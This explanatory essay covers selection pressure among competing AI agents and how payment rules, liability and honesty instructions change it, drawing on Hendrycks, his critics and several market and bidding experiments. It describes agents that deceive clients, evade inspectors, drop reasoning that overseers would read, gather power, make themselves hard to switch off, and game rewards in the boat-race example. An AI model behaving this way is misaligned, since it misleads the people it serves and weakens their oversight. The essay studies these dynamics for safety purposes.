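# Changing what competition rewards in AI agents: oversight, liability, honesty rules, coordination and central authority

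## How competition selects among AI agents, and two ways to intervene

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a bank account, with little human direction. Companies and armed forces choose among these agents much as they do among other products. They buy some, adapt the ones that do well, and drop the rest. Selection pressure is an environment's tendency to make agents with some traits spread and agents with other traits disappear. Some researchers worry that competition favours agents that deceive people, gather power and push humans out of decisions. Others think that buyers, regulators and courts can make competition favour safe agents. The disagreement matters for policy because a safety measure that leaves an unsafe agent with an advantage has to hold that agent back indefinitely, whereas competition reinforces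 a measure that removes the advantage.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates (heredity). None of these conditions refers to genes, so they can apply to languages, car designs or software.

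Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks natural selection will apply to AI agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he treats variation as easier to establish than heredity. Firms build different agents, and their customers adapt a general model to their own needs, such as defence for a military or profit for a retailer. Agents have no children, but heredity requires only that each iteration resemble the one before it. A developer can copy an agent exactly or modify last year's version, and even a developer who trains a new model from scratch reuses the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Rivals also imitate whatever sells.

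That leaves differential propagation. An agent's fitness is how fast people copy, buy, deploy or imitate it compared with its rivals, regardless of merit. An agent that its maker discontinues and nobody imitates has a fitness of zero. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer because it was slow and broke on many sites. Microsoft released the final version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

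George Price, a theorist of evolution, put the same logic into an equation. In its simplest form, which assumes faithful copying, the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is fitness and w̄ is average fitness. If agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads. If everyone is alike, or if the trait makes no difference to copying, nothing happens. Hendrycks concludes that selection among AI agents is assured and that only its intensity is in doubt. He expects it to be intense if agents adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds of them, and if economic or international competition is fierce.

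### From competition to agents that deceive

The equation doesn't show which traits will spread, so Hendrycks illustrates this with a story he labels hypothetical. As agents get cheaper and more capable, companies give them goals along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". Less careful companies loosen this to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the looser rule usually behaves like its stricter rival, but it can also break the law when doing so would be profitable and go undetected. Over many such occasions it does better, and other companies copy it.

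Meanwhile people hand over more decisions to agents. At first they check an agent's work, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save money. Their instructions also grow vaguer (a marketing team that used to write detailed briefs now asks for another campaign like the last one). To carry out vague instructions, an agent needs wider powers, such as access to accounts, control over other AI systems, and authority to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to delegate this much lose ground to those that do. In a more extreme military example, Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons but face certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not, and who might rationally accept that risk.

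Once agents hold positions like these, competition favours other traits too. An agent so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance will outlast one that is simple to switch off. Owners will also keep an agent that gets more done for them by gaining influence and resources, or one that merely convinces them it is useful. Hendrycks calls these traits "selfishness", meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. In this sense, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and so is a program that automates a task and leaves a person jobless. Finally, such agents help to build their successors, which weakens human influence over what the successors are like, and AI generations could pass in minutes.

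Evolution has also produced kindness, as in vampire bats that feed their hungry neighbours, but Hendrycks argues that the causes of such kindness would not make AI systems kind to people. Reciprocity requires a partner with something to offer, and humans may have little to offer a far more capable system. Kin selection, the process by which animals come to help relatives who share their genes, would lead AI systems to favour each other.

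The claim that selection will occur is close to true by definition. The claim that agents with looser constraints win rests on their having more options, and it holds only where violations are hard to detect or carry little penalty. As a historical example, Hendrycks cites the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose explicit rules engineers could inspect, to deep-learning systems whose workings nobody fully understands. This shows developers trading transparency for performance, but it doesn't show them trading away honesty, much less buyers preferring agents that seek power. More direct evidence that selection acts on AI agents comes from a simulated market in which the payment rule determined which agents survived.

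Hendrycks sorts the possible remedies by where they act, into objectives, internal safety and institutions. Objectives are what a developer rewards and punishes in training. Internal safety covers mechanisms within a single agent: an artificial conscience (a separate module that reviews the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones), tools for inspecting neural networks, and honesty constraints, which he thinks self-deception could defeat. Institutions act from outside the agent and include government regulation like that of aviation and what he calls an AI Leviathan, a coalition of AI agents and humans strong enough to restrain any single agent that defects. He expects each remedy to have gaps and recommends combining several so that they cover one another's gaps. His conclusion also urges companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive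 pressures".

This classification is useful for engineers but less useful for anyone worried about competition. A developer may design a training objective with great care and still lose the market to a rival that trained on a worse one. The classification would also put a regulation that occasionally punishes carelessness in the same category, "institutions", as one that makes care profitable. It therefore helps to divide remedies by how they affect competition.

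### Payoff changes and constraints

A payoff change alters which trait competition rewards more, so that the safer competitor gains on its rival. A constraint forbids or blocks a behaviour that would still be advantageous if it went undetected.

The following example is invented, numbers and all. Deceptive agents make up 1% of a population and honest ones the other 99%. In each round of buying and copying, the deceptive agents multiply r times as fast as the honest ones. After t rounds their share of the population is

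p(t) = 0.01 × r^t / (0.99 + 0.01 × r^t)

With r at 1.10, the share seems to change little at first. It is about 6% after 20 rounds and about 54% after 50.

If a remedy cuts r to 1.02, deceptive agents make up about 2.6% of the population after 50 rounds, which a regulator could report as a success. But their share is still growing because r is above 1, and it passes half after about 232 rounds instead of 48. Removing four-fifths of their advantage has only delayed them from becoming the majority. A remedy that cuts r to 0.95 brings their share below 0.1% within the same 50 rounds, and it keeps shrinking because r is below 1.

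The same arithmetic applies to a ban. If the law forbids deception, and inspectors catch and withdraw a fraction d of the deceptive agents each round while the rest multiply at the old rate, the effective ratio is 1.10 × (1 − d). That ratio is 1.02 if inspectors catch 7.3% per round and 0.95 if they catch 13.6%, and the break-even point is 9.1%. A constraint therefore differs from a payoff change only in degree. The effect of a ban ranges from nothing, if the authorities never enforce it, to a very strong payoff change, if they always do. Where a real rule falls in that range depends on the size of the penalty and on the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody finds a violation and traces it to whoever is responsible.

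The distinction is still worth keeping because a ban can select for agents that evade it. Suppose one in every hundred deceptive agents is good at hiding, so that inspectors catch only 2% of these skilled deceivers, compared with 13.6% of the clumsy ones. The clumsy ones dwindle as before, but the skilled ones multiply 1.078 times as fast as honest agents. By round 50 the skilled deceivers outnumber the clumsy ones more than five to one, though the ban looks successful because the two kinds together make up only about half a percent of the population. The skilled deceivers reach roughly 16% of the population by round 100 and become the majority soon after round 120.

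Something like this happens among people and firms. When the US government required cars to pass emissions tests, Volkswagen installed software that made its engines run cleaner during a test than on the road. Hendrycks comments that the government was only creating an incentive to pass the test. He also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, often severely, without getting rid of either, because many people inclined toward them restrain themselves when they would be caught.

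For any remedy, then, three questions need an answer, whether it is a law in force, a rule in an experiment or a proposal that nobody has tried:

- Does the safe competitor gain on its rival once the remedy is in force? In the example this asks whether the ratio is below 1, and a lower ratio than before is not enough.
- Does the remedy reward being safe, or only looking safe? The inspectors put clumsy deceivers at 0.95 and left skilled ones at 1.078.
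- Does it reach every competitor that matters? Agents outside the reach of a rule carry on at 1.10, and if they compete in the same market a small number of them is enough, given time.

### Breeders, buyers and the demand for a model

All of this assumes that competition among AI agents resembles natural selection in the ways that produce ruthless creatures. Boudry and Friederich (2025) deny this in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and kill the ones that attack people or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces. People control which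 AI systems reach the market, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving mutated copies of itself.

They add that selection comes in degrees, and that AI sits some way from the standard biological case. Companies borrow ideas from each other's products, so lines of descent tangle. Engineers make large deliberate changes where nature makes small random ones. (Borrowing cuts both ways, one might think. A good safety technique can jump between companies as easily as a dirty trick.)

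Boudry and Friederich use aviation to answer the objection that companies in a race will choose badly. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and accidents ruin reputations. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say nuclear power also grew safer over the decades. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list in advance the ways it can fail, and because its workings are opaque even to its makers. But neither difficulty is a reason to expect selfishness in particular, and breeders also worked for most of history without knowing about the molecules behind inheritance.

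Hendrycks anticipated the breeding objection in an appendix. He wrote that people in a competitive industry mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, and that a developer who breeds for unselfishness may lose to one who doesn't.

Each side is probably right about different traits. Human choice protects well against faults that buyers can see, such as biting in dogs or crashes in planes, but much less well against hidden ones, such as successful lying. Boudry and Friederich point out that an agent that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so the argument risks assuming what it sets out to explain. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if the selfishness built up over many generations without any designer reacting to it. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection will create scheming out of nothing. It is weaker where a few deceptive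 agents already exist, for whatever reason, and buyers who can't tell the difference copy them slightly more often than honest ones.

If the objection succeeds, the remedies to look for are those that influence the people who choose agents, such as better information for customers, liability and safety standards. All of these can change payoffs, and the record of aviation suggests that their effect can be strong. The aim would be to protect human control over which agents get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that agents that had "gone feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, would be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026) between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

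*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with the philosophers and argues further that because people select AI for being useful, it ends up submissive, even sycophantic. The danger, on this view, is that it confirms users in unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, which he lists among the traits that make a product appear useful. Selection can therefore produce harmful traits even when humans fully control it, as when customers reward flattering answers and get a sycophantic AI that is bad for them.

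It also suggests that selfishness may be the wrong thing to argue about. A sycophantic assistant need not want anything for itself, and Hendrycks's own definition of selfishness does not require a selfish motive. Boudry and Friederich observe that a weapon that a military bred for lethality would count as domesticated, because people would control its reproduction, but that this would not make it safer. If the danger lies in what agents do and how many of them do it, then training agents to be unselfish, or testing them for a drive to survive, would leave much of the danger in place. A remedy would have to address the harmful conduct and the people who profit from it.

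The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments and, by Cowen's account, a probability of doom above 80%, but no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. One is that people, at least in the early days, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and he doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. The other is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which an owner who cannot watch an employee's every move ties pay to results. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average earnings, such a contract may achieve the best possible outcome. A risk-averse agent would shirk somewhat. If AI agents shirked altogether, people might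 stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

A model would help in assessing remedies by replacing "competition favours deception" with a threshold, a level of detection or reward at which the ratio crosses 1. Cowen's contracts would change payoffs without banning anything. But they depend on paying for the right result, and Hendrycks gives an example of rewarding the wrong one. In a boat-racing game, researchers gave an agent points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and it scored higher than agents that went through the course in order.

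*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model that meets part of Cowen's demand. In the model, the reproduction of AI systems depends on how humans respond to them. People can restore a system after a failure, or give extra resources to systems whose behaviour they favour. Mutual benefit is not enough to explain why selection would favour alignment, which here means behaviour that benefits humans. Selection can settle on a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either does alone. If people target their help below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even when AI lineages cannot restore themselves. These results are mathematical and don't establish how accurate real buyers and developers are. The last result bears directly on the breeding argument, because it shows that AI systems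 unable to recover from failure on their own can still evolve without becoming aligned.

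## A simulated market in which the payment rule decided which agents survived

The models and stories about selection among AI agents leave open how quickly selection would act on real agents, and in which direction. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents earn money by solving sums, removed the ones that went bankrupt, and replaced them with altered copies of the ones that did well. The agents became accurate under one payment rule, but under another they became terse and nearly always wrong, although their pay under that rule did not depend on accuracy.

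### The rules and what they imply

Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, and differed only in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. A run began with twenty agents whose prompts were all rewrites of the same two sentences about an arithmetic-answering service. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers switched off extended thinking, a mode of reasoning at length before answering, so any working had to appear in an agent's ordinary output.

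Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and output was free. In the token market, there was no fine, but each output token (a word or a fragment of one) cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The researchers replaced it by drawing one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and having Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Rewriting, copying and bankruptcy together meet Lewontin's three conditions.

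Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was told how payment worked or that agents could go bankrupt. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds and got no feedback, so they could not plan for the market.

The payment rules fix who can survive. An agent that is right a fraction a of the time makes, on average,

100 − 500(1 − a) = 500a − 400

units per round in the accuracy market, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. A wrong answer costs a net 400 units, and three of them will bankrupt a new agent unless it has at least two right answers to set against them. In the token market an agent makes 100 minus the number of tokens it writes, and it breaks even at 100 tokens. An agent that guesses in 60 tokens gains 40 units a round. One that works the problem out properly in 400 tokens loses 300 a round and is bankrupt after four.

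The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. The first agents got 37% of answers right and wrote a little over 300 tokens each, so they lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market. A typical agent would run out of money in its fifth round in either market, but the habit that would keep it solvent was different in each.

### What evolved

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten populations in a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies, removing two agents at random each round and copying random survivors. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

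| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

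No run of the token market ended with higher accuracy or longer answers than any run of the accuracy market. The evolved prompts show how the agents reached these results. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Selection in the token market was strong. In eight of its ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs, although turnover was almost the same. The token market had also not stabilized by round 25. At 160 tokens an answer, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, and the market stayed full only because each newcomer started with 1,000 units to draw on. By then, the average agent in the accuracy market was making about 70 units a round.

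### Why the neutral condition matters

When copies differ from their parents in a consistent direction, Price's equation needs a second term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wδ) / w̄

Here δ is the average difference between a parent's trait and its copies' trait, and E is the average over the population. In the neutral condition, chance alone decides which agents are removed and which are copied, so the covariance is zero on average. Any steady change in the trait therefore comes from the rewriting.

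Agents' behaviour is likely to drift somewhat even without selection. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models for 50 steps with no selection, and found that properties such as toxicity drifted towards particular values wherever they had started. The drift was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Such drift makes selection experiments harder to interpret. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents could donate resources to one another, and the richer half of each generation survived to advise the next. Donations rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the model's existing tendencies explained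 part of the rise.

In the arithmetic experiment, the accuracy of the neutral populations drifted up from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117, 0.039 before correction). However, ten runs are too few to dismiss the change, and the researchers do not dismiss it.

Accuracy drifted up by 29 percentage points even in the neutral condition, where nothing was at stake, so the fine may account for only about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. That probably understates the fine's effect, since the accuracy market replaced fewer than half as many agents as the neutral condition and its prompts were rewritten fewer times. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points even though the rewriting seems to have been pushing it up, and it finished 57 points below the neutral condition. Comparing only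 the first and last rounds would therefore overstate the fine's benefit and understate the damage from the token market's rule. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the longer answers in the accuracy market, which were not significantly longer than those in the neutral condition.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it depends on how much the model writes. A language model gets a multiplication right more often when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens, than when it gives only a number. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from either market.

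Biologists call traits that change together in this way correlated traits, and Price's equation shows why selection on one moves the other. Suppose that an agent's fitness depends only on its token use and falls by b for every extra token. Then

Cov(w, accuracy) = −b × Cov(tokens, accuracy)

If longer answers tend to be more accurate, the right-hand side is negative and accuracy falls, though it appears nowhere in the payment rule.

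Dairy cattle breeders had the kind of control over reproduction that Boudry and Friederich describe, and they still reduced their cows' fertility without intending to. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* (Butler and Moore, 2018) reports that breeders got much of the last century's increase in milk by selecting for milk alone, assuming that better herd management would make up for any loss of fertility, which it did not. In Ireland the genetic merit of cows for milk yield rose by 25 kg a year between 1990 and 2001, while the share that calved after a first insemination fell from 55% to 44%. Part of the problem was that farmers had imported genes from North American herds bred for rich indoor feed, and then put the cows out to grass.

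The remedy was to select for both traits. Ireland adopted a breeding index in 2001 that counted fertility as well as milk, and fertility later accounted for 35% of the weight. Butler and Moore report that the decline has since reversed. Fertility in the Norwegian Red breed, whose index had included it for decades, held roughly steady between 1985 and 2005 while it fell elsewhere. Israel added conception to its index in 2000, and Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, found that genetic merit for conception then improved while protein and fat production kept rising, even though the genetic correlation between protein and conception was −0.38. The cows' actual conception rate still fell from 55.6% for those born in 1983 to 46.5% for those born in 2018, so factors other than breeding also affected it.

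The lesson for AI agent policy is that pricing one trait can change another that nobody priced or thought to measure. Pilgrim and colleagues point to sycophancy, which can reduce accuracy. Their prompts suggest another case. One from the token market includes the instruction "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", which removes the working that a human checker would want to read. A charge meant to save money would then also make agents harder to oversee. The experiment didn't measure this effect, but a regulator trying to make agents cheaper, faster or less likely to bother their users might want to.

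The link between two traits can also change. An agent with a calculator could give a right answer in a few tokens, which would probably weaken the link between accuracy and token use that ruined accuracy in the token market. Sometimes it may be easier to break such a link by technical means than to set the right prices.

### Pricing both traits at once

The accuracy market passes the three tests for a remedy only because its designers set it up to do so. Accurate agents gained on inaccurate ones, the rule covered all twenty competitors, and it rewarded real accuracy because the researchers knew every right answer and fined every wrong one. Buyers of AI services seldom know that much. If they catch only a fraction d of the errors, an agent with accuracy a earns an average of 100 − 500d(1 − a). The break-even accuracy is 80% when buyers catch every error, 60% when they catch half, and zero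 when they catch a fifth.

Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, whereas in some fields nobody can check the answers, or nobody bothers to. They propose a follow-up study with markets that price accuracy and token use together.

Adding the two rules together would bankrupt everyone, since even a perfect agent would have to answer in 100 tokens to break even. In an invented alternative, an agent earns 500 units per answer, pays one unit per token, and pays a fine of 500 for each error that checkers catch. An accurate agent, like the average one at the end of the accuracy market, is right 94% of the time and uses 443 tokens. A terse agent, like the average one at the end of the token market, is right 10% of the time and uses 160 tokens. If checkers catch every error, the accurate agent makes 27 units a round and the terse one loses 110. If they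 catch half, the accurate agent makes 42 and the terse one makes 115. The two earn the same when checkers catch about 67% of errors. Below that rate, competition favours the terse agent even though the fine is unchanged.

Engineers already select on both traits when they know the right answers. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes agents that evolved under a score for accuracy with a cost limit. The operator sets a budget per query, and agents lose points for cost only when they exceed it, so they gain nothing by spending less. On two public leaderboards, the resulting agents beat nearly all the best existing combinations of quality and cost.

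It is less certain that a market would arrive at such agents by itself. The arithmetic above compares only two averages, and agents somewhere between them might do better than either. Populations may also change abruptly where the arithmetic suggests a gradual shift. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a pre-registered experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, tested for a smooth response to changes in rewards and controls and found none in any of its populations. That is a reason to run the mixed market at many different prices.

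### How far the result carries

The experiment used one model, and another might behave differently. In Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell with GPT-4o under identical rules. The task was also artificial. Pilgrim and colleagues chose five-digit numbers after a pilot so that accuracy could rise or fall, and they also tuned the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The result shows that selection can do this to AI agents within 25 rounds, but gives little idea of how often it does so in commerce.

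The researchers deliberately kept the agents from communicating or trading with one another, to exclude strategy and collusion, but real agents will be able to strategize and collude. *Economy of Minds* (2026) analyses a market in which agents bid against each other and pay each other, and those that bid more than their work is worth eventually go broke. The theory predicts that competition in this market selects useful specialists, provided that payments track results.

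The study also didn't test for deception or the pursuit of power. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their terse agents to the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. The comparison is fair in his sense of "selfish", because the agents prospered by selling useless answers, but getting a sum wrong is not the same as lying. An agent that knows what is at stake may also behave differently from one that doesn't. When *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) told agents posting memes for profit that they had to hit a target to stay in the market, all ten models tested chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average.

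## Telling competing agents to be honest

The simplest way to stop agents from deceiving people is to tell them not to. A developer can add an honesty instruction in one line of text, without changing the reward for winning customers. The instruction is a constraint in the sense used above, so its value depends on whether agents follow it when a small departure would win the sale.

### Training on what an audience prefers

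El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried such instructions in three simulated markets. A language model wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for candidates for the US Congress, or social media posts about news articles. Each prompt combined a competitive goal with an instruction to be honest. For social media, they asked for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". In the other two markets, they told the model to stick to the product description or the candidate's biography.

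A second model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the audience by playing twenty characters with short biographies, drawn from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages on the same subject, wrote down some thoughts and picked a message. The characters did not see the source, so they could not tell accurate details from invented ones.

El and Zou used these choices to train two small models that anyone can download and modify, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages and then learns to reproduce the one that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each character thought of the two messages. Both methods minimise a loss of the form

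L = −log π(winner | source) − λ Σ log π(thoughts | source, both messages)

where π is the probability the model gives to a text, the sum runs over the characters, and λ is 0 for rejection fine-tuning and 1 for text feedback. Accuracy appears nowhere in the formula. The instruction to be faithful stays in the prompt, while training rewards whatever the audience liked.

In the headline results, each gain came with a harm. Sales rose 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Social media engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

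### What the percentages measure

The gains and the harms are on different scales. Each gain is the number of percentage points by which a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, so "6.3% more sales" means it won 56.3% of the contests. Each harm is the relative change in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged after comparing them with their source. GPT-4o flagged a sales pitch if a regulator would probably call it unfair or deceptive, and flagged a speech or post as disinformation if it contained figures that weren't in the source.

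Two of the three headline pairs also combine the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The table lists the gain and harm from each run together.

| Run | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged messages, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
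| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in a thousand. It may be noise, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those checks flagged 2.54% both before and after training. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable. Flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and all three checks gave similar results.

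Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was social media disinformation from Llama, which fell while engagement rose. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The general pattern held up better than the individual numbers. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation was flat on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four runs.

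Real people liked the trained model's pitches about as much as the simulated shoppers did. In a survey of 38 participants, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that lying was the cause. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained pitches. Even if every one of those won a sale it would otherwise have lost, they would explain less than half of the gain. Deception here looks more like a correlated trait that came along as training selected for persuasiveness.

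El and Zou trained every model with the instruction to be faithful, so we don't know how much lying the instruction prevented. Lying still increased in most of the runs. OpenAI imposed a firmer constraint by refusing to let them train GPT-4o-mini for the election task through its service, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs. That rule applies only to OpenAI's customers, and a campaign could train an open model instead, as El and Zou did.

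### Bidding for a contract

An agent can also change its behaviour without training, by rewriting its own instructions after a defeat. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception*, using 50 invented bidding scenarios. In one, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither of the two bidders can truthfully promise this, because the junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior developer needs only 10 days but costs at least $6,500.

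The client sees only what the bidders tell it. It is prompted to judge whether each bidder "explicitly" promised to meet the requirements, which offer is better value, and who sounds trustworthy. An auditor that can see the bidders' private profiles counts their false claims but doesn't influence the client's choice. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

After a session, the bidder learned whether it had won and what the client thought. It reflected on this and revised its instructions once. The table shows the six models' results before and after that revision, with prompts that neither allowed nor forbade deception.

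| Model | Contests won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 3.06 → 3.54 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
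| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 3.02 → 3.42 |

Every model won more and deceived more after the revisions. But GPT-5 had already made false claims in 94% of sessions, so the deception did not begin with the revisions. Increases in deception also did not correspond closely to increases in wins. DeepSeek's model had the largest increase in deceptive turns and the smallest increase in wins, while Qwen's win rate rose 36 points with hardly any more false claims per session. The revisions may have improved the bids in other ways, such as answering the client's stated concerns.

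The starting figures also have problems. They match those from contests in which each bidder sends a single proposal. The client had instructions to name a winner every time, yet across the six models the first bidder won about 6% of these contests and the second about 2%. The share of sessions with a false claim should also equal the share of turns with one when each session has only one turn, but the two figures differ. The rise from 6% to 48% is therefore poor evidence of how much the revision helped, particularly since an average bidder would win half of all two-way contests if each had a winner.

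### Agents told to reflect honestly

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the agents' reflection. They used three of the models, ten scenarios and prompts that permitted deception. They let some agents reflect freely and told others that strict truthfulness was a disadvantage and that they should win at all costs. They told a third group that they must not lie, "as being caught will ruin your reputation", and should win by being the best option.

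Agents advised to be honest often won, and Gemini won every contest, though these agents still lied. About 40% of their turns contained a false claim, compared with as many as 82% under free reflection. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, up from about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign that honest agents need more rhetorical effort to win. However, they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so the advice seems to have led to more lies in fewer turns. Checking one random turn would therefore have made these agents look more honest than they were.

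The honesty advice changed what the agents planned to do. Judging by their written reflections, Qwen decided about 90% of the time to stop deceiving. Kimi did so about 60% of the time, but still chose deception 30% of the time.

The difference was clearest when agents applied a strategy learned in one scenario to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen each won all nine with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won 67% with its honesty-guided strategy. Agents that had not revised their instructions won between 11% and 22%. A plausible reason is that a bidder can adapt false promises to any client but can make an honest case only from what it can offer. With only nine scenarios, though, the gap between 67% and 100% is three contests.

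### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

From these results, Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy". John Maynard Smith and George Price, whose equation appears above, introduced that term in 1973 for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. Write V(x, y) for what a seller earns by using strategy x when everyone else uses y. Deception (D) is stable against honesty (H) if

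V(D, D) > V(H, D)

or if those two are equal and V(D, H) > V(H, H). To test the first condition, one would fill a market with deceivers, add a few honest sellers, and see whether the honest ones died out.

The bidding experiment can't test this because it has no population. Only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, and only once. Nobody copied the winners or removed the losers, so selection could not make deception more or less common, and all the change came from the rewriting. Ying and colleagues reasonably stopped at one revision to keep long-term drift out of the results, so the experiment doesn't show what level of deception repeated revisions would settle at.

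The lack of a reputation matters just as much. V should include any later losses from a lie, but these scenarios end before any can occur. The junior developer who promises the shop in 14 days never reaches the deadline, and no future client learns that the promise was false. Agents were warned that being caught would ruin their reputation, but nothing in the simulation could make that happen. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that agents which lie readily can do well with a client who never finds out.

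### A year of selling snacks

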